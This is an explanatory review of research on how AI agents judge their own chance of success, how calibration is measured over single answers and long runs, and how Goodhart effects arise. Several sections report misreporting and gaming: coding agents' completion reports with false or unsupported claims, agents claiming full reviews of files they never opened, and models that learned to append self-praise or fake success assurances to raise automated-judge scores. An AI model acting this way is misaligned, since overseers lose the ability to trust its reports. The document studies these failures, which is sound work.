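# Overconfidence and Goodhart effects in AI agents that act on their own self-assessments

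## How an agent judges itself and acts on the judgement

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as a file editor or a command line and reading each tool's output before taking the next step. The same model can also judge its own knowledge, ability, speed or work, and these judgements are its self-assessments. A self-assessment given as a written probability, or as a phrase such as "very likely", is a stated confidence, often called "verbalized confidence" in the literature. Agents and the people who use them act on self-assessments, often when no other check is available.

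*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an engineer who wants a coding agent to fix an error in a login service. Before work starts, she asks for the chance of success and gets 72%, on the grounds that the issue is clear, the error message points to the problem and the fix follows patterns already in the code. Partway through, she asks again and gets 78%, with the comment that the diagnosis is correct. Once the patch is written, the estimate rises to 92%. She then asks for one more review, with instructions to look for faults, and gets 85% and a mention of minor concerns, but the patch fails.

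Each of these figures comes from an agent that is separate from the repairing agent but runs on the same underlying model. Each agent sees a different amount of the work. The difference between checking one's own work and asking a colleague to check it is less clear for a language model than for a person. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) notes that models typically have no explicit way to distinguish words they produced from words a third party gave them.

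An agent can misjudge more things than a model that answers one question. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as systems that break a goal into a plan, call tools, retrieve documents, keep a memory and carry on over many steps. Such a system may misjudge its knowledge (such as how a database treats an empty file), its ability (such as whether it can finish a repair with the tools it has), how long the job will take, or the quality of what it has produced. An agent may know every fact that a repair requires and still fail because a tool returned bad output. Lin and colleagues point out that examining the model itself cannot measure that part of the uncertainty.

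### From the estimate to the action

An agent first has to decide whether to take on a task. Its advance estimate of its chance of success is meant to determine how many turns and how much thinking to spend, or whether to pass the task to a stronger model. *Blind Spots* (2026) compared small and large models on command-line tasks and asked each to estimate its chance of success from the task description alone. All of them overestimated it, by 13 to 41 percentage points in the reported figures.

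An agent with a sensible decision rule can still make bad decisions if it overestimates its chance of success. Suppose a failed job costs as much as a successful one earns, so the agent should accept any job with a better than 50% chance of success. If it estimates its chance at 72%, it expects an average gain of 0.44 of the fee. If the true chance is 35%, it loses an average of 0.30 of the fee. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found this pattern in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates, but those estimates were too optimistic.

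Once work has begun, the agent has to decide whether to continue. Kaddour and colleagues collected estimates after 25%, 50% and 75% of an agent's steps. If such estimates fell reliably when a run was heading for failure, an operator could stop it early or bring in a person before it used up more time. This matters more in longer runs, because later steps build on earlier ones. Lin and colleagues describe how an early mistake affects everything that follows, until it is hard to locate from the final output.

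The third decision an agent bases on its confidence estimate is whether to ask for help. In the simplest arrangement, someone sets a threshold, and the agent turns to a person or a stronger model whenever its confidence falls below it. Declining to answer or act because confidence is too low is called abstention. If the agent's estimates are always above the threshold, it will never ask for help, however often it fails.

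The agent's last judgement is its report that the work is done. Kaddour and colleagues describe the natural use of an estimate made after the work, which is to send patches with low estimates to human reviewers and accept the rest automatically. In practice, developers often rely on the report to make this decision, even when it contains no numerical estimate. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, observe that developers rarely follow each action, so the agent's report becomes their main account of what has changed. In one of their cases, a user complained of missing database tables. The agent added code to create the tables and wrote that they would now exist before anything tried to read them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The new code passed its instructions to a routine that discarded them all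 because each began with a comment.

Yang and colleagues annotated 435 work reports from real sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents retracted after a user challenged them, 69.3% overstated the task's success.

False reports of this kind do not all begin with a mistaken self-assessment. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models sets of files to review and checked the tool records to see which files each agent had opened. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final response either claimed a full review or did not mention the unread files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.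 The evidence that the review was incomplete was already in the agent's context, so the agent could have reported accurately without making a forecast. The paper's definition of overclaiming makes no assumption about intent. The results show that completion reports are unreliable, but they leave open whether the model misjudged its work or produced the usual closing sentence without judging it at all.

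### What the estimate might rest on

An engineer could give the same reasons for the 72%, but would also remember earlier repairs, including those that looked easy and went wrong. A language model has no record of its own attempts unless someone supplies one. In the first stage of training, which Kadavath and colleagues call "a form of human imitation", it learned to write from text in which people describe the work of people. That text contains many remarks that a clear issue with a precise error message is a quick fix, but nearly all of them are about human programmers.

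One hypothesis is that a model's stated confidence is roughly what a knowledgeable person would write about a task of that description. That confidence would be accurate only to the extent that the model's abilities resemble those of the people described in its training text. The hypothesis is a simplification, since later training on tasks with graded outcomes may leave some trace of the model's successes and failures in its weights. If it is roughly right, giving a model a record of its own results should improve its estimates, and another model should be able to predict that model's successes almost as well as the model itself can.

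*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports an extreme case of a confidence estimate that isn't based on past results. An agent running on a small open model in a simulated household stated a confidence of exactly 0.50 at the start of every task in a 64-task test. Its success rate in that environment was 20.1%. Both figures are from before the researchers trained the agent on the outcomes of its own runs.

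Kadavath and colleagues had tried supplying a record four years earlier, using questions instead of tasks. They distinguished P(True), the probability a model gives that a particular answer is correct, from P(IK), for "I know", the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it answers. To train P(IK), they sampled 30 answers from the model to each question and graded them. If 20 were right, the training data for that question held 20 examples labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". The model thus learned to predict how often it would be right, and it gave this prediction through an extra output added to the network.

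On new trivia questions of the same kind, the model's predicted chances of answering correctly matched how often it did. The predictions also changed with the information in the prompt. When the largest model was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dated from 2013, it put its chance of answering correctly at 18%. That rose to 78% when an encyclopedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question. On other kinds of task the match was often poor, so accurate self-assessment on one kind was weak evidence of accurate self-assessment on another. A model trained only on trivia mostly rated itself too low on other tasks.

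Kadavath and colleagues tested whether the model had learned about itself or just which questions are hard for everybody. They took two models with the same design but different training texts and looked at trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. The first model's average P(IK) was 0.463 on questions that only it got right and 0.408 on questions that only the other got right. For the second model, the figures were 0.477 and 0.409. The gap of about six points shows some self-knowledge, but not much.

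Later work found even less evidence that models have private knowledge of whether their own answers are correct. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), two large open models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, learned to predict both their own and each other's correctness on exam questions. Private knowledge should have made each model better than the other at predicting its own correctness. But in one comparison Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did, and in another the two were about equally good at predicting either model's correctness.

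Other findings fit the hypothesis less well. Barkan and colleagues report that some models became less overconfident after experiencing failure within the same conversation, while others did not, so a record helps only a model that uses it. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) reports that measurements of an agent's internal activity indicated success far more reliably than the text it generated. Some of the missing information may therefore be present in the model but not reflected in its stated confidence.

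Kaddour and colleagues carried P(IK) over to agents as P(IS), "probability that I succeed":

P(IS) = P(an agent running on model M succeeds at task t, given information I)

The information I changes over a run. At the start it holds the task description and perhaps the existing code, later it includes a partial record of the work, and at the end it includes the finished patch. P(IS) concerns a whole sequence of edits, commands and tests, whereas P(IK) concerns a fact that the model either produces or does not. The kind of record that made P(IK) trainable therefore takes much longer to collect for P(IS). A model can generate thirty short answers quickly, but a single run in the experiments of Kaddour and colleagues could take about 15 minutes, so thirty runs of that length would fill a working day for one task.

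### Three kinds of overconfidence

Psychologists studied overconfidence in people long before anyone studied it in machines, and they used the word for several different things. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separates three of them. Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did, as when a student believes he got five questions right on a ten-question quiz but got three. Overplacement is ranking yourself too high against others, as when a student thinks her score was the best in the class but half the class beat her. Overprecision is being too certain about any belief. When researchers ask people for a range that has a 90% chance of containing the length of the Nile, the true figure falls inside such ranges less than half the time.

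Agents can show all three kinds of overconfidence. An agent can expect to finish more tasks than it does (overestimation), prefer itself to a better-suited model (overplacement), or promise a delivery time within far too narrow a margin (overprecision). But experiments usually ask an agent for its probability of success on one task, and Moore and Healy show that this format cannot separate overestimation from overprecision, because an agent that is too sure its patch works is both overrating the patch and being too certain. For agents, overconfidence therefore usually means the average stated probability of success minus the actual success rate, when that difference is positive.

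Moore and Healy also give a reason to expect even a careful judge with no vanity to overestimate their performance on hard tasks and underestimate it on easy ones. Suppose someone expects to score 5 out of 10 on a quiz and has only a vague sense afterward of how it went. The reasonable estimate lies between the prior expectation and that vague impression. On average, this estimate will be too high if the quiz was hard and the true score is 2, and too low if it was easy and the true score is 9.

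Many tests of agents use hard tasks, so task difficulty may explain part of the reported overconfidence. In *Blind Spots*, every model gave lower estimates on the harder of the two task sets, but its success rate fell further, widening the gap by two or three points. Difficulty cannot be the whole explanation, though. When Kaddour and colleagues had GPT-5.2-Codex review finished patches, its average estimate was 73% and the success rate was 35%. If estimates lie between the starting expectation and the truth, the starting expectation must have been above 73%. Such an expectation could come from text about human programmers, who do tend to get their repairs working in the end, though the experiment does not test this.

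### Goodhart's law and its two routes

A confidence score that is somewhat too high would be a small problem if people only read it, but the problem grows when they use it to control something. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it for control. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* gives this original alongside the popular version, which is that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Its example is IBM, which once paid programmers by the line of code and so made lines of code a worse guide to productivity. For agents, the measure is confidence, which is meant to track success, and it can come under pressure in two ways.

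The first is selection, as when an operator accepts every patch with a stated confidence of 90% or more, or gives each job to whichever agent states the highest confidence. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, model the simplest case as a measure equal to the goal plus random error, with a cut-off on the measure. Some patches clear the cut-off because they are good, and others because the error was large and positive. The chosen patches therefore tend to do worse than their scores. This effect is called regressional Goodhart, and decision analysts know a close relative as the optimizer's curse. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates it with a basketball team picked on height alone. Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes the measure to values where its old relation to the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read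 too low when the wind is stronger than they can withstand.

Confidence is still useful after selection of this kind. Arbital credits Garrabrant with observing that, when measure and goal are positively correlated and normally distributed, taking the highest measure is still the best available way to get a high value of the goal. On average, the operator gets a worse result than the confidence score indicated, but a better one than a random pick would give. How much better depends on discrimination, meaning whether the agent gives higher confidence to its successes than to its failures. If it does not, the differences in confidence are only errors, and choosing by them is no better than choosing at random.

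The second route is training, where the target becomes confidence or a score that confident writing can raise. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish selection from intervention, which changes the system that produces the measure. Their simplest example of intervention is a teacher who changes the grades. Selection leaves the agent unchanged, but training changes what it writes, so a model rewarded for sounding certain can learn to do so without doing better work.

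Yang and colleagues describe two cases in which a model added favorable claims to its own output. In a training project called SALMON, the assistant began to append evaluations of its own answers, calling them helpful or perfect, until the researchers added a principle against judging its own performance. In Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that learned to simulate tool output inserted assurances of success into that output, and its scores from an automated judge rose while its accuracy did not. Whether such claims raise scores depends on the judge. Yang and colleagues also cite a test in which a fixed piece of persuasive text, with no information about the task, won less than 1% of comparisons judged by GPT-4.

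## How calibration is measured, from single answers to long runs

An operator who relies on an agent's confidence needs to know whether the figures are about the right size (calibration) and whether they are higher for the tasks it goes on to complete (discrimination). An agent is calibrated if it completes 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance, 20% of those to which it gives 20%, and so on. If Y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and c is the confidence, calibration means that

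P(Y = 1, given c = p) = p, for every value p that the agent states

An agent can be calibrated without discriminating, or the reverse, and the common scores respond to the two properties differently. For n tasks with confidences cᵢ and outcomes yᵢ:

- Overconfidence = average of cᵢ − average of yᵢ
- Expected calibration error (ECE) = sum over groups of (tasks in group / n) × |success rate in group − average confidence in group|
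- Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²
- AUROC = P(cᵢ > cⱼ, given yᵢ = 1 and yⱼ = 0), with ties counting one half

To compute ECE, evaluators group tasks by confidence, often using ten ranges of equal width. The Brier score needs no groups. AUROC is the chance that a randomly drawn success had higher confidence than a randomly drawn failure, so an agent whose confidence is uninformative scores 0.5. Lower is better for ECE and the Brier score, and higher is better for AUROC.

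### Ten tasks and three agents

Suppose three agents each attempt ten tasks and complete three. Agent A puts its chance of success at 0.8 on every task, and Agent B puts it at 0.3. Agent C puts it at 0.9 on the three tasks it completes and 0.6 on the seven it fails.

| | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | +0.50 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.5 |
| Agent B | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
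| Agent C | +0.39 | 0.45 | 0.255 | 1 |

Agent A's Brier score, for example, is (3 × 0.2² + 7 × 0.8²) / 10 = 0.46.

Agent B has a perfect ECE, but its estimates are all the same, so they don't help in choosing between tasks. Agents A and B have the same AUROC, although A predicts eight successes in ten, B predicts three, and both achieve three. Agent C's estimates separate its successes from its failures perfectly, yet its ECE is nearly as bad as A's and its Brier score is worse than B's.

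Which agent is most useful depends on how the operator uses the ratings. An operator who accepts any work rated 0.75 or higher accepts all ten of A's results (seven of them bad), none of B's, and only the three good ones from C. If the operator lowers the threshold to 0.5, they also accept C's seven bad results.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that an agent gets the best expected score by stating the probability it believes. If the true chance is q and the agent states p, the expected score is

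q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on p, so the score is lowest at p = q. This property also makes such rules candidates for training rewards. ECE lacks it, because Agent C could withhold what it knows, state 0.3 throughout and get a perfect ECE.

A single Brier score still combines several quantities. Lin and colleagues cite Allan Murphy's 1973 decomposition, which starts with the calibration error, subtracts a term for how well the agent separates easy cases from hard ones, and adds a term for how unpredictable the outcomes are overall. This gives 0 − 0 + 0.21 = 0.21 for Agent B and 0.255 − 0.21 + 0.21 = 0.255 for Agent C. Although the totals are close, C's confidence scores would be much more informative once their scale is corrected, because they separate easy cases from hard ones, while B's convey only its average success rate.

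Recalibration corrects the scale afterwards by fitting a function from stated confidence to observed success, either a smooth S-shaped curve (Platt scaling) or a rising staircase (isotonic regression). For Agent A, the function maps 0.8 to 0.3 and turns A into B. For Agent C, it maps 0.9 to 1 and 0.6 to 0, which removes all the error on these ten tasks, but a fair test would need new tasks. Both methods keep the order of the original figures, apart from creating ties, so neither can rank successes above failures if the original figures did not.

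ECE also depends on how evaluators draw the groups. If one group covered everything from 0.5 to 1, Agent C's ECE would fall from 0.45 to 0.39 with no change in its answers. Small groups also push ECE upward by chance. A calibrated agent that states 0.3 on ten tasks completes exactly three only about 27% of the time, and every other result counts as error. Lin and colleagues point out that choices about grouping can change which method ranks best.

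### Asking for a percentage

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for a number. This works with any model, including commercial ones whose internals outsiders cannot inspect, and adds a line to the output.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, used this method on 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each model answered 200 private multiple-choice questions three times and gave a whole number from 0 to 100 for the chance that its answer was correct. The prompt explained that 25 meant a random guess among the four options. Some questions were spatial puzzles or multi-step calculations. Others asked for a particular word from a well-known book, or for a fact that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

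The table gives some of the results. Its last column is the Brier score of a forecaster who, like Agent B, states the model's overall accuracy every time. That score is accuracy × (1 − accuracy).

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
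| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were right about equally often, but Sonnet's percentages were far more informative about which of its answers were right. ffrench-Constant and colleagues compare every model with a score of 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and stating 25% each time. Five of the 15 models did worse. The comparison is a little harsh, because a random guesser is wrong so often that its results are easy to forecast. Claude Opus 4.1 is among the five, yet it beat the constant forecast. Gemini 2.5 Pro's percentages did about as well as one fixed number, and Flash-Lite's did much worse. Nearly all of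 Flash-Lite's stated confidences were either near 25% or above 80%.

The stronger models were also underconfident at times. On the questions about unknowable facts, they usually stated 25% confidence but were right considerably more often than that. Within the GPT-5 family, the version with the least reasoning scored 0.141, compared with 0.117 for the standard setting and 0.121 for the high setting. The difference between the standard and high settings is within the variation between runs. The human result comes from one volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, so it is weak evidence about people in general.

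An evaluator can normally see whether an answer was right, but not how likely it was to be right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) introduces LifeEval, a test that uses American life tables to calculate that chance. The test gives the model a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Claude Haiku 3 stated an average chance of 79.8% when the actual average was 53.0%, and it rounded every figure. Gemini 2.5 Pro stated an average of 53.4% when the actual average was 53.8%, and it rounded only 18% of the time. Rounding is a small problem for calibration but a larger one for discrimination, since an operator cannot rank a hundred tasks that all have a confidence of 90%.

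### Hedging words, token probabilities and repeated samples

Agents' reports rarely contain percentages, but they do contain phrases such as "this should fix the problem", which evaluators have to turn into numbers before they can score them. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025), a second model, Llama 4 Maverick, read sentences with hedging words and estimated how likely each speaker thought the statement was. Its estimates put the phrases in a sensible order, with "almost certain" above "unlikely", but this does not show that human readers would assign the same numbers.

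*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) compares the wording with the model's own measured confidence instead of with the facts. The property it measures is faithful calibration. For a response of L sentences, the score is

F = 1 − (1/L) × Σ |decisiveness of sentence − model's intrinsic confidence in it|

Suppose an agent writes "The patch fixes the login error" with a decisiveness of 1.0 but an intrinsic confidence of 0.6. It then writes "It may also speed up the query", with decisiveness and confidence both at 0.5. The gaps between decisiveness and confidence are 0.4 and 0, so the score is 1 − (0.4 + 0)/2 = 0.8. A model that is certain of a false claim and states it without hedging gets a perfect score, so faithful wording is only as reliable as the confidence it expresses. A model that is nearly always certain could also score well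 by never hedging. The study therefore uses a version of the score that accounts for how each model's confidence is distributed.

*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews several earlier experiments, which suggest that models' wording matches their confidence poorly. Eikema and colleagues (2025) found considerable inconsistency in how models use hedging words, which further training reduced. Ulmer and colleagues (2025) found that models hedge little and tend to favour sounding helpful and decisive. Harsha and colleagues (2023) asked models to rate their confidence in their own step-by-step explanations and got an average of 94%, whatever the quality of the explanation.

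Token probabilities provide a measure of confidence that doesn't depend on how the model describes its own confidence. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and computes a probability for every candidate. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter it picks can serve as its confidence. Longer answers are harder to score this way, because the probability of a whole text shrinks as the text grows. Different wordings of the same answer also split the probability among them, as with Lin and colleagues' example of "Paris," "It's Paris," and "The capital of France is Paris." Many commercial services do not reveal these probabilities.

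Another method is to ask the same question several times, group the answers by meaning, and take the share that agree as the confidence. This needs no access to the model's internals, but a model that makes the same mistake every time will score as highly confident. With agents, the number of generations grows quickly, since ten samples at each step of a 50-step run means 500 generations. Lin and colleagues add that repeating a whole run may be impossible if it sends a message or deletes a file, because the second attempt would start from a changed environment. Agreement between actions is also harder to judge, because commands that look different can have the same effect, while commands that differ by one character can have very different effects. Researchers with access to a model's internals can also train a small probe to estimate confidence from its internal activity.

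### Letting the model answer or delegate

All these methods produce a number that someone else has to interpret. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2026) instead studied the choices models make. Metacognition is the ability to monitor and control one's own internal states. Psychologists test it in animals by letting them decline a trial when they are unsure, and Ackerman adapted this idea for 17 language models in what he calls the Delegate Game.

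Each model saw a record of 50 questions showing how often a simulated teammate was right. For each new question, it chose whether to answer or pass the question to the teammate, aiming to maximize the team's correct answers. Ackerman had already tested the model on the same questions, so he could check whether it passed on the ones it would have got wrong. Models passed on those questions more often than chance would explain, but the relationship was weak. After controlling for visible signs of difficulty, the highest correlations were roughly 0.3 to 0.5, and they varied between sets of questions. Models relied heavily on those signs, sometimes instead of any self-knowledge, and Ackerman could not rule out that he had left some of the signs uncontrolled.

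Whether a model answers or delegates depends on its confidence and on the threshold it applies, and a badly placed threshold can waste a useful confidence signal. A preliminary report on the same game, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?*, covers 11 models. Eight improved on their solo accuracy on difficult science questions, but only two did so on short factual ones. Most models' choices were still related to what they knew on both kinds of question. Grok-3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too often, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered too often. The same pattern appeared when the models had no teammate and could pass instead, so misjudging the teammate does not explain it.

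Ackerman's other test, the Second Chance Game, measures whether a model can predict its own answers. The model sees a question it has answered before, is told that its answer was wrong but not what it was, and has to pick a different one. To succeed, it must work out what it would have said. In the control condition, the model is told that its earlier answer was lost. Several models changed their answers more often in the game than in the control, but only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini did so on both sets of questions in a way that no simpler strategy explained. Models that did well in this game did not always delegate well, and Ackerman treats the two as separate skills.

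### Confidence over a run of many steps

*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, by Dawn Song, Sharon Li and others, observes that most research on model uncertainty still concerns single questions and answers. In a run of many steps, the agent can give a new estimate after each one, and the correct estimate changes as it learns more. At step t, the quantity it should be stating is

qₜ = P(the task eventually succeeds, given everything seen up to step t)

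In principle, an evaluator could find qₜ by copying the run at step t, finishing it many times from there, and counting the successes. The value should fall after a harmful action and rise after a reassuring test result.

Lin and colleagues show that multiplying an agent's confidence in its individual steps can give the wrong probability that the whole run succeeds, even if every step estimate is calibrated. In their example, a run has two steps that depend on the same coin flip. Each step succeeds half the time, so the agent correctly states 0.5 for both, and the product is 0.25. But the run succeeds half the time if both steps need heads, and never if one needs heads and the other needs tails.

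In tests on ALFWorld, a simulated household in which agents find and move objects, errors tended to cluster in the same runs. For Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gave an estimate that 49.0% of runs would complete those steps without an error, as the researchers defined it, but 62.2% did. Multiplication can also overestimate success, because it compounds any overconfidence in the steps. If an agent states 0.95 confidence in each of four independent steps but succeeds at 85% of them, multiplying its stated confidences gives 0.81 for a run that succeeds 52% of the time.

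Evaluators usually reduce all the estimates from a run to one number, which may be the last estimate, the average or the lowest. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) does this, then applies the usual formulas for AUROC, ECE and the Brier score. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) proposes versions of ECE and the Brier score for whole runs, on the grounds that one failed step can ruin a run however confident the agent was about the others.

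Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, in *Evaluator Failure Modes in Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, argue that a run's estimates can pass such tests and still be badly wrong as probabilities. AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, so an agent could compress them all into the range from 0.90 to 0.99 without changing their order, and its score would stay the same. ECE would reveal the problem if most of that agent's runs failed. But an agent could get a perfect ECE score by replacing every estimate in a group with the group's average, discarding whatever it knew about individual runs.

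They object to how the evaluator reduces a run to one number before computing the Brier score. If only the last estimate counts, the earlier ones can be anything, although an operator would need those to stop a failing run. Averaging can even reward exaggeration. Suppose a run's chance of success is 0.5 at the start and 0.8 after an encouraging first result. An honest agent states 0.5 and then 0.8, which average 0.65. An agent that states 0.5 and then 1.0 averages 0.75, which is closer to 0.8, so its expected Brier score is 0.1625, better than the honest agent's 0.1825. If the evaluator takes the lowest estimate, the agent can gain by opening with 1.0 whatever it believes.

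Their remedy, which *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) sets out in full, is to score every estimate against the final outcome with a proper scoring rule and add up the results:

Trajectory Proper Score = Σ wₜ × S(estimate at step t, final outcome)

The weights wₜ are positive and fixed beforehand. By default, earlier steps get larger weights, such as 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6 in a three-step run. The expected score at each step is best when the estimate equals qₜ, so the expected total is best only when every estimate equals its qₜ.

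Raghu and colleagues tried this with Gemma 4 31B on 201 runs of Tau2-Bench, a test for conversational agents. The model's stated confidences were almost all 0.90, 0.95 or 1.00. Platt scaling changed AUROC by only 0.010 but improved the new score by 5.67. Their version of the score takes the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, which has no lower limit. A failed run scores −3.0 if the agent's confidence was 0.95, and −4.6 if it was 0.99. The choice of rule therefore explains much of the size of the improvement, since no change on the Brier scale could exceed 1. Before Platt scaling, the agent's estimates scored far worse than a constant forecast at the average success rate. Afterward, they scored only 0.008 better than that forecast, so they contained almost no information about which runs would succeed.

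Evaluators also have to decide how to treat unfinished runs. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, Raghu and colleagues excluded 192 of 500 runs because the agent's output was malformed. Of the remaining 308 runs, 145 reached the step limit without an outcome. These were about three times as long as the completed runs and probably involved harder tasks, so dropping them would test the agent on easier work. The agent's average confidence in the two groups differed by only 0.007. Raghu and colleagues counted the unfinished runs as failures, which raised the recalibrated agent's score from −0.816 to −0.657. The score rose without any improvement in the agent's performance, because its corrected estimates were low and low estimates score well on runs counted as failures. Counting all of these runs as failures is pessimistic, since some might have succeeded with more steps. All of these experiments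 used one model with one set of agent software.

### A protocol for testing estimates during a run

Lin and colleagues propose a simpler calculation with more checks. They collect the agent's estimate of final success at several checkpoints in each run, compare each estimate with the eventual outcome, and compute ECE over all of them together. This trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE) requires only a record of whether each run succeeded, not a judgement of every step. Evaluators must choose the checkpoints without regard to the estimates and switch off any mechanism that stops runs when confidence is low, because early stopping would change which runs they see.

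Their experiments show that a single figure for all checkpoints can hide large errors at individual steps. An agent on Qwen2.5-32B answered 300 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several articles, taking at most six steps on each. Its TC-ECE was 0.125. Its average estimate was 0.166 below the success rate at the first step and 0.320 above it by the sixth, so part of the error cancelled out when the researchers combined the steps. Recalibrating on all checkpoints together cut TC-ECE to 0.028 but left the overconfidence at late steps almost unchanged. The protocol therefore calls for reporting the gap at each step, with its sign and the number of runs used to calculate it.

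Some of this drift would appear even if the agent repeated the same estimate throughout. Runs that go well end early, so most of those still going near the step limit are likely to fail. On HotpotQA, 77.1% of the runs that ended after three steps succeeded, against 13.3% of those that reached the limit. A calibrated agent would therefore lower its estimate as the steps pass.

Lin and colleagues accordingly compare the agent with a formula that predicts success from the number of steps taken so far and nothing else.

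| | Agent's TC-ECE | Step count's TC-ECE | Agent's AUROC | Step count's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.125 | 0.046 | 0.591 | 0.562 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.209 | 0.021 | 0.533 | 0.755 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.650 | 0.009 | 0.293 | 0.768 |

On ALFWorld, where runs could last 50 steps, the number of steps taken predicted the outcome better than either agent's stated confidence. Llama's AUROC was below 0.5, so its higher confidence tended to accompany failure. Recalibration brought its TC-ECE below 0.001 by making the estimates nearly constant, which left them almost unable to separate successes from failures (AUROC 0.498). Calibration error alone would still have ranked this estimator as the best in the comparison. On HotpotQA, the differences were too uncertain to favour either predictor.

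Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer commercial model, got more of the same HotpotQA questions right than Qwen (71.7% against 65.7%), but its TC-ECE was twice as high, at 0.248, and it was overconfident at every step. Its estimates still ranked runs better than the step count did, so results from one model and task are a poor guide to the next. The study used only small open models for the long runs and has no comparable test of a frontier model over 50 steps.

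The comparison formula must use only what was known at the time. When Lin and colleagues let it use the final length of each HotpotQA run, its AUROC rose from 0.562 to 0.645, because length partly reveals the outcome. They also advise that evaluators should resample whole runs when calculating margins of error, because estimates from one run share a single outcome, and refit any recalibration for each resample. Evaluators should also compare the worst step with what chance would produce. In a simulation of a perfectly calibrated agent, the ECE of the worst step was typically 2.2 times the combined figure because few runs reached the late steps, which is close to the ratio of 2.3 for the agent on Qwen2.5-32B.

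On the HotpotQA data, recalibrating with 25 runs of known outcome improved calibration in about three quarters of trials, and with 200 such runs, it did so in almost all trials. Neither amount improved discrimination.

An agent can also be wrong in opposite directions about its current step and the run as a whole. On ALFWorld, both agents on average underrated their individual steps throughout the run, but in the last ten steps they greatly overrated their chance of finishing. When they made their first error, their confidence in the action still averaged about 0.85. They often recovered the lost progress, but fewer than one in ten of the runs with an error finished successfully within the 50-step limit.

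## Stated confidence compared with people's and with the model's internal signals

If a model's stated confidence is roughly what a knowledgeable person would write about the same task, its mistakes should resemble people's mistakes. Its stated confidence should also depend mostly on how the task looks, and much less on anything inside the model that tracks its chance of success. Psychologists have looked for the resemblance by giving people and models the same tasks. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks work internally, have compared stated confidence with the activity that produces it.

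### People and chatbots on the same tasks

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared people with chatbots on five tasks between November 2023 and March 2025, two of which were forecasts. Over ten weeks of an American football season, 502 people, ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard predicted the winners of upcoming games and estimated how many of their predictions would be right. People got 60.6% right and had estimated 58.7%. ChatGPT got 66.4% and had estimated 67.1%, while Bard got 56.7% and had estimated 65.7%. On nine Oscar categories, 106 people averaged 3.65 correct predictions and expected 4.29. ChatGPT averaged 5.20 and expected 5.83, and Gemini 1.0 Ultra averaged 6.13 and expected 6.13. On these forecasts, the chatbots were about as well calibrated as people or better, although each made only one set of football predictions a week.

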